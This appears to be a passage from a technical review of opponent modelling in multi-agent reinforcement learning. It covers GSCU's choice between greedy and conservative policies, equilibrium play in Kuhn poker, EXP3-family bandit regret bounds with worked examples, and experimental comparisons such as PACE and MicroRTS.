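The simplest source of error is having too few observations. If an agent predicts the 50-25-25 opponent from its raw move frequencies, the average error is about 0.12 after 20 games and takes about 75 games to fall below 1/16. But after only 20 games, the agent would already choose paper about three quarters of the time and earn an average of 0.18 in the next game. Greedy play can thus be profitable well before the bound guarantees it.

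If the opponent is outside the training set, more games may only make the agent surer of a known type that doesn't match it.

Old observations are misleading just after an opponent switches strategy. If the 50-25-25 opponent changes to only scissors after 1,000 games, the error of plain fictitious play jumps from almost zero to about 0.75. The available gain is now 1, so the bound guarantees a profit once the error falls below 1/4, which takes about 2,000 more games. The agent actually starts winning after about 125 more games.

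An opponent may also mislead the agent deliberately. Ganzfried and Sun describe a player who starts very cautiously, then becomes aggressive when others try to exploit this caution. This can also happen without planning, when a player looks cautious by chance and later takes advantage of that reputation. Deception is especially dangerous because the opponent can steer the agent towards the most damaging error, which makes the worst case in the bound much more likely.

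An agent's posterior usually reflects the first source of error, because it is wide when there are few observations. It can be narrow and wrong in the other three cases.

Ganzfried and Sun argue that when the opponent model is probably close to the truth, it is too pessimistic to plan for a worst-case opponent, as restricted Nash responses partly do. Their argument is strongest for fixed opponents with long records of play, and weaker after an opponent changes strategy, when the old model may be far from the truth.

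### Where a conservative policy comes from

In a small two-player zero-sum game, a computer can calculate an equilibrium and use it as the conservative policy. One way to do this is counterfactual regret minimisation, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests on Kuhn poker, a game with only twelve distinct decision points, six for each player. The algorithm repeatedly simulates play between two policies. At each decision point, it gives more probability to actions that would have done better earlier. The average of the policies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

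In Kuhn poker, the second player has a single equilibrium policy, but the first player has a family of them, each with a different probability α, between 0 and 1/3, of bluffing with a jack. For a given α, the first player bets a king with probability 3α and, after checking a queen, calls a bet with probability α + 1/3. Every policy in the family guarantees the first player the minimax value of −1/18.

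*Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes GSCU's conservative policy in Kuhn poker as an equilibrium policy. Ma, Wang and colleagues used a generalist policy instead when they tested GSCU in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. The instructions for Fu and colleagues' code don't name the conservative policy for predator-prey. That game has continuous movement and is too large for an exact equilibrium calculation, so a conservative policy for it would normally come from training or hand-written rules.

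One way to train such a policy is to build a population in which each new policy learns to respond to a mixture of the earlier ones, as in fictitious play and a related method called double oracle. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2024) notes that these methods converge to an equilibrium even in rock-paper-scissors. An agent trained only against its latest version could keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors. But the convergence result depends on accurate best responses, and reinforcement learning finds only approximate ones in large games.

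The worst-case loss of a trained policy is usually an estimate. Researchers can train an opponent to exploit the policy and measure how much that opponent wins, but a stronger opponent might win more. In *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, Zhang and Sandholm say that earlier techniques for games accessible only through play gave no guarantee on exploitability. They propose certificates that provide this guarantee without requiring the whole game to be explored.

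Playing against an equilibrium policy is a much weaker test. Murgoci and colleagues found that their poker agent nearly broke even against one in Leduc hold'em. This shows that the agent plays reasonably well, but not that it is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper also breaks even against the equilibrium policy of uniform play, even though it has the highest possible exploitability.

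### What conservative play costs

In Kuhn poker, equilibrium play by the first player gains nothing from many of the opponent's mistakes. Suppose the second player avoids obvious blunders by always betting or calling with a king, always folding a jack to a bet, and never betting a queen after a check. However often it then bluffs with a jack or calls with a queen, every equilibrium policy of the first player earns exactly −1/18 per hand. For example, if the second player bluffs too often, its extra winnings against queens equal its extra losses against kings.

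A greedy policy can exploit these mistakes, but it can lose heavily if the opponent changes. Suppose the second player always folds a queen to a bet and otherwise plays its equilibrium policy. One best response for the first player is to bluff with every jack and otherwise follow the equilibrium policy with α = 0. The table shows what happens if the second player then starts calling with every queen.

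| First player's policy | Opponent folds every queen | Opponent calls with every queen |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | −0.056 | −0.056 |
| Bluffs with every jack | +0.111 | −0.389 |

The bluffing policy gains 1/6 of a chip per hand over equilibrium play before the change and loses 1/3 of a chip afterwards. Bluffing therefore does better than equilibrium play only if the opponent folds queens more than two thirds of the time.

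Ma and colleagues tested several methods as the first player, against opponents that avoided these blunders. Best responses to the ten test opponents averaged 0.077 per hand. Equilibrium play earns −0.056 against each of them, so it gives up about 0.13 per hand. GSCU averaged −0.041 over 100 hands, only slightly better than equilibrium play alone. Ma and colleagues attribute its poor start partly to the conservative policy it uses. Their own method, PACE, averaged 0.047.

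Equilibrium play does profit from cruder mistakes. Ganzfried's random opponents in Kuhn poker could make mistakes such as folding a king, and the most profitable equilibrium policy won money from them, though less than a third as much as best responses did. Even this result overstates what a real player could expect from equilibrium play, because the player wouldn't know in advance which equilibrium policy would do best.

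Crude mistakes are common in complicated games. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Equal Share*, observe that agents using equilibrium strategies often beat people at two-player zero-sum games, because people's play tends to be far from equilibrium. Conservative play may therefore be enough to win, though by less than it could.

A conservative policy can also prevent the agent from learning about the other agents. In Ma and colleagues' Overcooked tests, each partner handled only the ingredients and dishes it preferred. GSCU's generalist policy rarely served the right dish, so the partner mostly stood still and revealed little about its preferences. GSCU succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 55% for PACE, which receives an extra reward during training for identifying its partner.

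### When equilibrium play guarantees nothing

Equilibrium play has a minimax guarantee only in two-player zero-sum games. Ge and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, they all get 0. Otherwise, the two players in the majority get ½ each and the third loses 1. "Everyone plays 0" and "everyone plays 1" are both equilibria, but a player that follows the first while the others follow the second loses 1 every round.

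Choosing at random would reduce the average loss to ½, and no policy can guarantee a better result in this game. Yet a player that observes the others can copy them and lose nothing, so opponent modelling is a way to play safely here as well as to win more. But it doesn't always work. Ge and colleagues prove that in some symmetric games, no policy can secure an equal share of the total payoff if the opponents use different policies or adapt freely.

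Similar problems arise when two players' interests partly agree. Suppose two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. They get 5 each if both choose the stag, but a hunter who chooses it alone gets nothing. A hare is always worth 2. Both choosing the stag is an equilibrium, but a hunter who chooses the stag risks getting nothing. Choosing the hare guarantees 2 but gives up the chance of getting 5.

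Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, argues that planning for the worst case is too cautious in such games, because it assumes that others will try to hurt the agent even when this lowers their own payoff. In the stag hunt, for example, a partner who abandons the hunt also reduces its own payoff from 5 to 2. Ganzfried proposes a "safe equilibrium", which assumes that the others act rationally with a chosen probability and may do anything the rest of the time. A safe equilibrium always exists for games written as a table of strategies and payoffs, but finding one is PPAD-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every game.

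## Choosing between greedy and conservative play with a bandit algorithm

GSCU treats the greedy and conservative policies as two options and learns from rewards which one to play. An agent could instead play greedily whenever its posterior is narrow and conservatively whenever it is wide, but a narrow posterior can still be wrong.

### The adversarial bandit

In a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, a gambler repeatedly chooses one of K machines to play and sees only what that machine pays. In the classical version, each machine's payouts follow a fixed probability distribution, so the gambler can estimate a machine's average payout more reliably the more they play it. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, drop this assumption. In their adversarial version, each machine can have any sequence of rewards between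 0 and 1.

A bandit algorithm can choose between the greedy and conservative policies using only the reward the agent actually receives in each episode. The agent could use its opponent model to estimate what the other policy would have earned, but that estimate would be least reliable when the model is wrong, which is when the choice matters most. The algorithm should allow for rewards that change over time, because the opponent may change at any time and alter what both policies earn. The greedy policy also changes as the agent's posterior improves or goes out of date.

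The agent has to choose at random. If it followed a deterministic rule that the opponent knew, the opponent could make the agent's next choice earn 0 and the other option earn 1. After 1,000 episodes, the agent would have earned 0, while playing one of the two options every time would have earned at least 500. In *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025), the adversary may know the agent's algorithm but must fix every option's result before the agent's random draw.

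### EXP3 step by step

The standard algorithm for this problem is EXP3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It gives each option i a weight w_i, which starts at 1. Before each choice, it turns the weights into probabilities:

p_i = (1 − γ) w_i / (w₁ + … + w_K) + γ/K.

Here γ is the exploration rate, not the discount factor. With two options and γ = 0.1, the agent chooses each option with a probability of at least 0.05. Without this minimum, the agent might abandon the greedy policy after a few bad episodes and never try it again, even if its opponent model improved.

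The agent draws an option from these probabilities and receives its reward x_i. EXP3 then computes an estimated reward for every option:

x̂_i = x_i / p_i for the option played, and 0 for the others.

Dividing the reward by the probability, known as importance weighting, makes up for the episodes in which the agent doesn't play an option. Suppose the greedy policy would earn 0.6 and the agent plays it with probability 0.2. Its estimated reward is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 when the agent plays it and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. Without the division, an option would gain weight just because the agent played it more often.

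Finally, EXP3 updates the weights:

w_i becomes w_i × exp(γ x̂_i / K).

For example, take a greedy and a conservative policy with equal weights and an exploration rate of 0.1. Each has a probability of 0.5. The agent draws the greedy policy and earns 1, so the estimated reward is 1/0.5 = 2. The greedy policy's weight becomes exp(0.1 × 2/2) = exp(0.1), or about 1.105, and its next probability is

0.9 × 1.105/2.105 + 0.05 ≈ 0.52.

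If the agent then draws the conservative policy and earns 0.5, the greedy policy's probability falls back to about 0.51.

A reward of 0 leaves all the weights unchanged, so the relative weight of a greedy policy that keeps losing falls only when the agent plays the conservative policy and earns a reward above 0. Because the estimated rewards are correct on average, the log of the ratio of the two weights changes by γΔ/K per episode on average, where Δ is the difference between the two policies' rewards. With γ = 0.1 and a greedy policy that earns 0.5 more than the conservative one, the greedy policy typically needs about 40 episodes to reach 2.7 times the conservative policy's weight.

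### What the guarantee means in short matches

Regret is the total reward of the best fixed option in hindsight minus the agent's own total. Auer and colleagues prove that EXP3's expected regret after T choices is at most

(e − 1)γG + (K ln K)/γ,

where G is the total reward of the best option. The first term is the cost of exploring and grows with γ. The second is the cost of learning slowly and shrinks with γ. Since G can't exceed T, the best setting when the agent knows T is γ = √(K ln K / ((e − 1)T)), which gives the bound

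2√(e − 1) √(T K ln K).

For two options and 1,000 choices, γ is about 0.028 and the bound is about 98. If the agent used γ = 0.1 instead, the bound would rise to 186.

| Choices | Bound on total regret | Bound per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 31 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 309 | 0.03 |

After ten choices, the bound is almost as large as the most the agent could lose. Even after 1,000, it may be uninformative when the two policies earn similar amounts. Choosing between them by a coin toss has a regret of ΔT/2. Against the 50-25-25 opponent in rock-paper-scissors, paper earns 0.25 more per game than uniform play, or 0.125 more when rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The bound then falls below the regret of a coin toss only after about 2,440 games.

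In Kuhn poker, a player can win or lose up to two chips per hand, so the range of payoffs is four chips. Bluffing with every jack against a player who always folds queens earns 1/6 of a chip more per hand than the equilibrium. If greedy play has that advantage, the same comparison takes about 22,000 hands, but Ma and colleagues' Kuhn poker matches lasted only 100 hands.

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a tighter bound of √(2TK ln K) for a version of EXP3, which is about 53 for two options and 1,000 choices. With this bound, the rock-paper-scissors comparison takes about 710 games and the poker comparison about 6,400 hands. Another version gradually reduces its learning rate so that the agent doesn't need to know the length of the match in advance. The bound for that version is 74 in the same case.

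No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the square root of T. Auer and colleagues prove this with options that give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, except for one that gives 1 slightly more often. They make this advantage smaller for longer matches, so the agent never has enough data to reliably identify the better option. But their lower bound on regret is only about 2 for two options and 1,000 choices, far below the guarantees above. EXP3 may also do much better than its guarantee, which covers every possible sequence of rewards.

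### GSCU's selection loop

With EXP3 as the selector and one choice per episode, a loop like GSCU's would work as follows:

1. The agent draws the greedy or the conservative policy, using the current probabilities.
2. It plays the episode with that policy. If it has drawn the greedy one, the response network receives an embedding from the current posterior.
3. It rescales its return to between 0 and 1, divides it by the probability of the policy it played, and updates that policy's weight.
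4. It updates the posterior from the opponent's actions.

Having only two options keeps the regret bound low. If an agent stored ten separate responses and chose among them with EXP3, its bound after 1,000 episodes would be about 398, four times the bound with two options. GSCU's single response network combines these responses into one option, which the posterior adapts to the opponent.

The bound is also lower when the agent chooses more often. In a 1,000-hand match of Kuhn poker, the original EXP3 bound is about 390 chips if the agent chooses before every hand. If it chooses once every ten hands, it makes only 100 choices, each with ten times as much at stake, and the bound rises to about 1,235 chips. In a longer game such as predator-prey, however, changing policy in the middle of an episode would make it unclear which policy had earned the final return.

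The agent can update its posterior after conservative episodes as well as greedy ones, since the opponent's actions are evidence under either policy. But conservative play may reveal less about the opponent, as it did in Ma and colleagues' Overcooked tests. In Kuhn poker, the first player always checks under the equilibrium policy with α = 0, so the agent would have to play a different policy to discover that its opponent folds queens too often.

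This also makes the regret guarantee less meaningful. The guarantee compares the agent's earnings in each episode with what the greedy policy would have earned given the posterior the agent actually had. An agent that had played greedily from the start might have learned more about the opponent and earned more. The agent can therefore have low regret against the greedy option even when the greedy policy is poorly informed.

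### Does switching beat staying with one policy?

Fu and colleagues say that choosing between the greedy and conservative policies gives GSCU "a theoretically better regret than adhering to either" one. Whether this is true depends on what the agent knows about the opponent beforehand.

Consider 1,000 rounds of matching pennies, with 1 point for a match and 0 for a mismatch. To isolate the effect of the selector, suppose the agent's opponent model always predicts heads. The greedy policy therefore always plays heads, while the conservative policy plays at random and averages 0.5 points per round. The table uses EXP3's original bound of 98.

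| Opponent | Always greedy | Always conservative | EXP3, at least | Perfect switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 1,000 | 500 | 902 | 1,000 |
| Always tails | 0 | 500 | 402 | 500 |
| Heads for 500 rounds, then tails | 500 | 500 | 402 | 750 |

If the agent knew its opponent, it could pick the better policy and do at least as well as EXP3's guarantee. But each fixed policy has a regret of 500 against one of the first two opponents, while EXP3's expected regret is never above 98. The claim therefore holds in the sense that EXP3 has a lower worst-case regret than either policy. This advantage grows with the length of the match, because the worst-case regret of each fixed policy grows in proportion to T, while EXP3's grows only with the square root of T.

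The same reasoning applies if we measure the agent against a true best response. Suppose the greedy policy falls short of that response by R_g over the match and the conservative policy by R_c. EXP3 then falls short by at most min(R_g, R_c) + 98. This bound is smaller than the worse policy's shortfall only if R_g and R_c differ by more than 98. It is never smaller than the better policy's shortfall, so EXP3 can't be relied on to play well if both policies are poor.

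EXP3 is also less safe than conservative play. In matching pennies, with payoffs on the usual scale from −1 to 1, random play averages 0, but EXP3's bound allows a loss of 195 points over 1,000 rounds. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) shows that an agent in a symmetric zero-sum game can limit its expected loss to a constant and still win an amount proportional to the number of rounds, T, against a weak opponent. Its regret is at most a constant against one chosen strategy and roughly √T against the best one. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) uses a simpler method for keeping an agent's total reward above a set floor. The agent follows an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm unless a bad round could take the total below the floor, in which case it plays the safe option.

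### Certainty or past success

Despite GSCU's name, a bandit that learns only from rewards doesn't measure how certain the agent is about its opponent. EXP3 uses the option played, its probability and the reward, but not the width of the posterior. If both weights start at 1, the agent is as likely to play greedily as conservatively in the first episode, when it knows nothing about the opponent.

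Past rewards can be a better guide than the width of the posterior when the posterior is narrow but wrong, as it may be for an opponent outside the training set. A rule based on width would keep choosing the greedy policy, while EXP3 would gradually shift towards the conservative policy if that policy earned more. However, EXP3 responds slowly to small differences in reward. If greedy play loses 0.05 per game in rock-paper-scissors, EXP3 with γ = 0.1 needs about 800 games to give the conservative policy a weight 2.7 times as large.

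EXP3 offers little protection against brief errors. Suppose the opponent switches policy and the posterior takes 20 episodes to catch up, during which the greedy policy earns 0 and the conservative one 0.5. With γ = 0.028, the greedy policy's weight relative to the conservative one falls by only about 13% on average. The agent therefore keeps playing greedily and takes most of the loss, but it also keeps the greedy policy available for when the posterior has recovered. With a slower posterior or a higher exploration rate, the agent could start avoiding the greedy policy just as it becomes useful again.

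Other methods use a direct measure of confidence. OMIS, for example, follows its search only when its confidence passes a threshold. Jing and colleagues added the threshold because errors in the opponent model and in the estimated values made the search unreliable in some states. This rule reacts without waiting for a record of rewards, but it relies on the same opponent model and value estimates.

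An agent could combine certainty with past rewards using EXP4, another algorithm by Auer and colleagues. EXP4 gives weights to "experts", which are rules that recommend a probability for each option. It updates each expert's weight according to how strongly that expert recommended the option that earned the reward. One expert might always recommend greedy play, another conservative play, and a third greedy play only when the posterior's standard deviation is below 0.3. The theorem also requires the experts to include one that recommends all options equally.

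With these four experts, two options and 1,000 episodes, the same calculation as for EXP3 gives a regret bound of 138. If the certainty rule switched at exactly the right moment in the last row of the table above, it would earn 750, so EXP4 would earn at least 612 on average. If the rule failed completely, EXP4 would still earn at least 362. The agent would therefore lose little by testing the rule compared with what it could gain.

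### When the better option keeps changing

EXP3's guarantee is weak against the opponent that plays heads for 500 rounds and then tails. The guarantee is relative to the best fixed policy, and either fixed policy earns 500 points against this opponent. The guarantee is therefore the same as for an opponent that always plays tails, although perfect switching would earn 250 points more.

The algorithm also adapts slowly. With γ = 0.028, the greedy policy's weight typically grows to about 35 times the conservative policy's over the first 500 rounds. After the switch, the ratio shrinks at the same average rate, so the weights take about another 500 rounds to become equal again. EXP3 loses in the second half roughly what it gained in the first, and ends near 500.

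EXP3.S, a variant by Auer and colleagues, prevents a weight from falling too far behind. After each update, it adds a small share of the total weight to every option. With two options and 1,000 rounds, this share is about 0.14%. If the best sequence of choices consists of S segments, each with a single option, and the agent tunes γ to that number, its expected regret against the sequence is at most

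2√(e − 1) √(KT(S ln(KT) + e)).

For one switch, S is 2 and the best γ is about 0.14. If every estimated reward equalled its average, the two weights would become equal about 75 rounds after the switch, instead of 500. The drawback of the higher exploration rate is that the agent plays each policy at least 7% of the time, even when one is clearly worse.

The bound for EXP3.S in this example is about 496, so the algorithm guarantees about 254 of the 750 points that perfect switching would earn. EXP3 guarantees 402, although EXP3.S would probably adapt much faster. With a single switch halfway through, a match has to last about 3,000 rounds before EXP3.S has the higher guarantee.

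An agent can also restart EXP3 on a schedule. If it resets the weights every 250 rounds, its regret compared with the best option in each block is at most 49 per block, or 195 in total. The switch after 500 rounds falls between two blocks, so the agent earns at least 555 on average. If the switch came in the middle of a block, the guarantee would be at most 63 points lower. But if the opponent never changed, restarting would double the regret bound from 98 to 195. The best schedule depends on how often the opponent switches, which the agent usually doesn't know.

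### Regret that adapts to the opponent's switches

A bandit that chooses between two policies is limited by how well those policies can perform. Other algorithms learn their policies during play and have guarantees for the whole game. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) runs a form of EXP3 over complete policies. Whenever the opponent reveals a new policy, the algorithm adds responses to every possible mixture of the opponent's policies so far. These responses are sufficient because the best policy in hindsight is always a best response to some mixture of the policies the opponent has used. The difficulty therefore depends on the number of opponent policies, not on the far larger number available to the agent.

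The problem is much harder if the agent can't see the opponent's actions. In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that regret against the best fixed policy can then grow as fast as √(2^H K), where H is the number of steps in an episode and K is here the number of episodes. With 20 steps, this falls below K only after more than a million episodes, so no algorithm can guarantee low regret in a match of realistic length. Researchers therefore compared the agent's reward with the minimax value, a much easier target.

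Liu and colleagues propose a target between the two, the "empirical Nash value", which is the most the agent could guarantee if the opponent were limited, in each state, to the policies it used during the match. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors in half the games, then swaps the frequencies of rock and scissors for the rest. The agent can average 1/12 of a point per game against either policy by playing rock two thirds of the time and paper one third.

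| Comparison | Reward per game |
|---|---|
| Minimax value | 0 |
| Empirical Nash value | 0.083 |
| Best fixed policy in hindsight | 0.125 |
| Best response to each policy in turn | 0.25 |

The empirical Nash value equals the return of a best response if the opponent never changes, and falls towards the minimax value as the opponent uses more varied policies.

Apart from constants, logarithms and factors such as the length of an episode, the regret against this target is at most

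min{√K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK)},

where L is the number of times the opponent switches policy and C measures the variance of its policies. With 10,000 episodes and four switches, √(LK) is 200. With 100 switches, it is 1,000, but the other expression is at most about 564 even when C is as large as K. The algorithm doesn't need to know L or C in advance.

The algorithm runs a separate adversarial bandit for each state and step to choose among individual actions. Each bandit's reward combines the immediate reward with an optimistic estimate of the next state's value. Each bandit restarts after a certain number of visits to its state, and this number grows over time. Another procedure checks for signs that the opponent has changed and restarts the whole learning process if it finds them.

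This result is for a different problem from GSCU's choice between two policies. It needs no opponent model or training opponents, but it applies to games with a limited number of states, and the agent must learn how to act in each one. The guarantee is also weaker than "adapts to switches" may suggest, because the bound can grow and the target can fall when the opponent uses more varied policies. Low regret therefore doesn't mean that the agent has responded well to each new policy.

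### Exp3.P and the EAD algorithm

EXP3's guarantee applies to the average over many matches, and a single match can go much worse. When an option has a low probability, its estimated reward is usually zero but occasionally very large, because EXP3 divides the observed reward by that probability. Auer and colleagues note that this could raise the regret in a single match to the order of T^(3/4), instead of √T.

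Their variant Exp3.P adds a bonus to the estimated reward of every option, including those the agent didn't play. The update becomes

w_i becomes w_i × exp[(γ/3K)(x̂_i + β/(p_i √(KT)))],

where β depends on how reliable the guarantee has to be. For two options, 1,000 episodes and a 95% guarantee, β is about 6.5. An option with a probability of 0.05 then gets a bonus of about 2.9 per episode, while one with a probability of 0.95 gets about 0.15. The bonus makes it less likely that a run of bad luck will cause the agent to neglect a good option.

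With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of Exp3.P is at most

4√(KT ln(KT/δ)) + 4√(5/3 · KT ln K) + 8 ln(KT/δ).

In the example above, with δ = 0.05, the bound is about 859 out of a possible 1,000, so it rules out very little. After 100,000 episodes, it falls to about 0.09 per episode. The theorem gives a stronger kind of guarantee than EXP3's, but it is useful only in much longer matches.

*Exp3.P-Based Autonomous Decision Algorithm Against Nonstationary Opponents With Partially Known Policies* (EAD) combines this kind of selection with embeddings and Bayesian updates like GSCU's. It assumes that the agent knows some of the policies the opponent may use. EAD uses reinforcement learning to train a "targeted policy" that responds to these known policies, and the bandit algorithm chooses between it and an "adversarial policy". These options correspond closely to GSCU's, with the adversarial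 policy as the alternative when targeting the opponent works poorly.

EAD's analysis includes a bound on regret and a lower bound on the targeted policy's expected reward. Regret compares the agent only with the better of its two policies, so an agent can have zero regret and still lose every episode if both policies lose. The lower bound on reward rules this out under the conditions of the theorem, but it can only be as good as the agent's knowledge of the opponent's possible policies.

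Like GSCU, EAD was designed for opponents that change policy, and it was tested on Kuhn poker and a grid version of predator-prey. Auer and colleagues say that their bounds also hold when the opponent reacts to the agent's earlier choices. But the comparison still holds the opponent's actual moves fixed, whereas policy regret accounts for how those moves would have changed if the agent had chosen differently.

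## Experimental results for GSCU and later tests of opponent modelling

Fu and colleagues tested GSCU on Kuhn poker and predator-prey, and reported in 2022 that it outperformed the best earlier methods. Their code has four test settings for each game. Opponents come from the training set in the "seen" setting, are new in the "unseen" setting, and include both kinds in the "mix" setting. In the "adaptive" setting, the opponent starts from one of five initial policies and adapts during play.

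In 2025, Zhu, Du and colleagues reported in *Exp3.P-Based Autonomous Decision Algorithm Against Nonstationary Opponents With Partially Known Policies* that EAD, the similar method based on Exp3.P, was effective in Kuhn poker and a grid version of predator-prey. As with GSCU, the designers tested their own method. When Ma and colleagues compared GSCU with PACE in 2024, GSCU did much worse.

### GSCU in a later comparison

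In Kuhn poker, Ma and colleagues described each opponent by its probabilities of calling a bet with a queen and of bluffing with a jack after a check. They drew 40 random opponents for training and ten others for testing, and each test match lasted 100 hands. The agent had five episodes with each new partner in Overcooked, and five episodes in a version of predator-prey where it and another predator chase two prey. In predator-prey, the agent sees only a small area unless it visits a watchtower, and its reward is closer to zero when the predators stay near the prey.

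The table includes three other opponent-modelling methods. LIAMX is a version of LIAM that retains information from earlier episodes. LILI learns to predict the agent's next observation, treating the opponent as part of the environment. The generalist also retains information from earlier episodes, but it has no separate training task for modelling the opponent.

| Method | Kuhn poker, chips per hand | Overcooked, success rate | Predator-prey, reward |
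|---|---|---|---|
| Best responses | 0.077 | 100% | −2.82 |
| PACE | 0.047 | 55% | −3.93 |
| LIAMX | 0.027 | 10% | −4.34 |
| LILI | 0.025 | 9% | −4.71 |
| LIAM | 0.024 | 5% | −4.62 |
| Generalist | 0.012 | 11% | −4.73 |
| GSCU | −0.041 | 10% | −4.72 |

GSCU came last in poker and scored about the same as the generalist in the other two games. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because GSCU needs the opponent's observations and actions after each episode, which PACE doesn't need. But GSCU's response policy trained on only 1 million hands of poker, or at most 2 million decisions, while the other methods had 5 million steps.

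Even a fixed policy can do better than −0.041 against opponents like these. Suppose the first player always bets a king, checks and calls with a queen, and checks and folds with a jack. If both of the opponent's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this policy breaks even on average, while best responses earn 0.083. GSCU therefore lost chips in a setting where an agent could break even without any opponent model. However, the fixed policy isn't safe, because it loses 1/6 of a chip per hand to an opponent that never bluffs and folds every queen to a bet.

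Ma and colleagues' scores combine the effects of GSCU's embedding, response policy and bandit, but a rough calculation suggests that conservative play was not the only reason for GSCU's low score. Conservative play, which follows an equilibrium policy, earns −0.056. If GSCU used it for half the hands, its greedy play averaged about −0.026, which is still worse than the generalist. For its greedy play to match LIAM's 0.024, GSCU would have had to play conservatively in about 82% of hands.

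The matches were also too short for a bandit to learn much, since EXP3's guarantee is uninformative after 100 hands, let alone five episodes. GSCU updates its opponent model once after each episode, so in Overcooked and predator-prey it makes only four updates before the final episode.

Fu and colleagues designed GSCU for opponents that change policy, but none of the opponents in this comparison did. The comparison therefore tests how quickly GSCU can identify a new opponent.

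### Changing partners and human players

Ma and colleagues tested PACE with changing partners in Overcooked, but they did not include GSCU. The agent played ten episodes, with a new partner from the sixth episode onward. The agent cleared its memory whenever its latest result fell below a threshold, set four fifths of the way from its worst result so far to its best. PACE succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 55% when its partner stayed the same. LIAMX and the generalist each succeeded about 12% of the time.

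Much of PACE's success came from seeking information. When it was trained without the reward for identifying its partner, its success rate fell to 17%, because it no longer learned to visit the room where it could watch the partner. In poker, PACE played aggressively for the first ten hands and reached a showdown in about 64% of them. It lost some chips at first but saw more of the opponent's cards.

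PACE also needed varied training partners. It succeeded 19% of the time when its 18 training partners preferred only two recipes between them, and 55% of the time when their preferences covered all nine.

In a study with ten people playing Overcooked, PACE succeeded in 50% of episodes and LIAMX in 7%. PACE's result is close to its score with scripted partners, which suggests that the scripts were reasonable substitutes for people in this game. But Overcooked players share a goal, so they have no reason to mislead the agent, whereas a poker player might.

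### Choosing strategies in a real-time strategy game

GSCU's bandit has only two options. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) tested a bandit with many more in MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which players collect resources, build armies and attack each other. The bandit issues four commands, for the economy, the types of military unit, the army's posture and the use of workers. A single neural network learns to carry out all 192 combinations.

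During training, the bandit uses Thompson sampling. It randomly draws a plausible win rate for each combination, based on past games, then chooses among the combinations with the highest draws. This leads it to try combinations whose value is still uncertain. In the tests, the bandit no longer learns from results. It uses the agent's observations so far to estimate which training opponents the current one resembles, then issues the commands with the highest expected win rate.

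Leenders and colleagues compared this agent with a network that had the same basic architecture and amount of training but no commands. They also ran the command-trained network with fixed commands, which they had chosen for each opponent in separate games. The table shows win rates against the four strongest opponents, excluding draws.

| Opponent | In training set | Ordinary network | Bandit | Fixed commands |
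|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | No | 1% | 34% | 47% |
| TMA | Yes | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| agent_sota | Yes | 61% | 93% | 90% |
| obiBotKenobi | No | 55% | 97% | 100% |

All three agents won at least 95% of decisive games against each of the other eight opponents.

The bandit agent did far better than the ordinary network against three of the four strongest opponents, but so did the agent with fixed commands. Changing commands during a game therefore added no measurable benefit. Choosing different commands for each opponent didn't help either. Using the best commands for each opponent gave a win rate 3 percentage points higher than the single best combination in the games that Leenders and colleagues used to select them, but no higher in new games. They conclude that the improvement came from training the network with commands.

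The commands could still decide a game. Against an opponent called coacAI, building light units from one mid-game position won all eight games, while building heavy units from the same position lost all eight. But against every other opponent, light units were the best choice or within 2 percentage points of it. An agent has little to gain from recognising its opponent if the same response works against nearly all of them.

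This result doesn't rule out larger gains from adaptation in other strategy games. The posture and worker commands had no clear effect on the network's behaviour, so the bandit had far fewer than 192 distinct strategies. Leenders and colleagues also trained each agent only once and compared the agents on a single map.

The fixed-command test would also be a useful control for GSCU. If GSCU's response network did equally well when given the same embedding for every opponent, its results would not depend on recognising opponents.

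### Predicting the destination of a hidden opponent

Opponent modelling should help more when the agent can't see what its opponent is doing. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp test this in a game where two players compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid. The agent sees two squares away in thick fog and five in thin fog. A transformer predicts the opponent's destination, and a DQN receives this prediction as a map of probabilities. The baseline is the same DQN without the map.

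Both agents trained against an opponent that usually heads for the nearest food. Petran and Edelkamp then tested them against the same opponent, against a new one that picks food at random, and against a tracker. The tracker sees the whole grid and goes to the food closest to the agent, among the food it can reach before the agent does.

The table shows results on a map with seven pieces of food, where an even split would be 3.5 each. The advantage is how much more food the agent with predictions collected per episode. For the last column, Petran and Edelkamp set the prediction map to zero during the test.

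| Opponent | Fog | Advantage | Advantage with map set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training opponent | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Training opponent | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| New food-seeker | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| New food-seeker | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The predictions helped against both food-seekers but made little difference against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that a food-seeker's destination is new information to the agent, while the tracker's plan depends on the agent's own position, which the agent already knows.

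Setting the map to zero removed the whole advantage in five of the six cases, so the agents were relying on the predictions during play. However, a blank map is an unfamiliar input, and errors from that may account for some of the loss.

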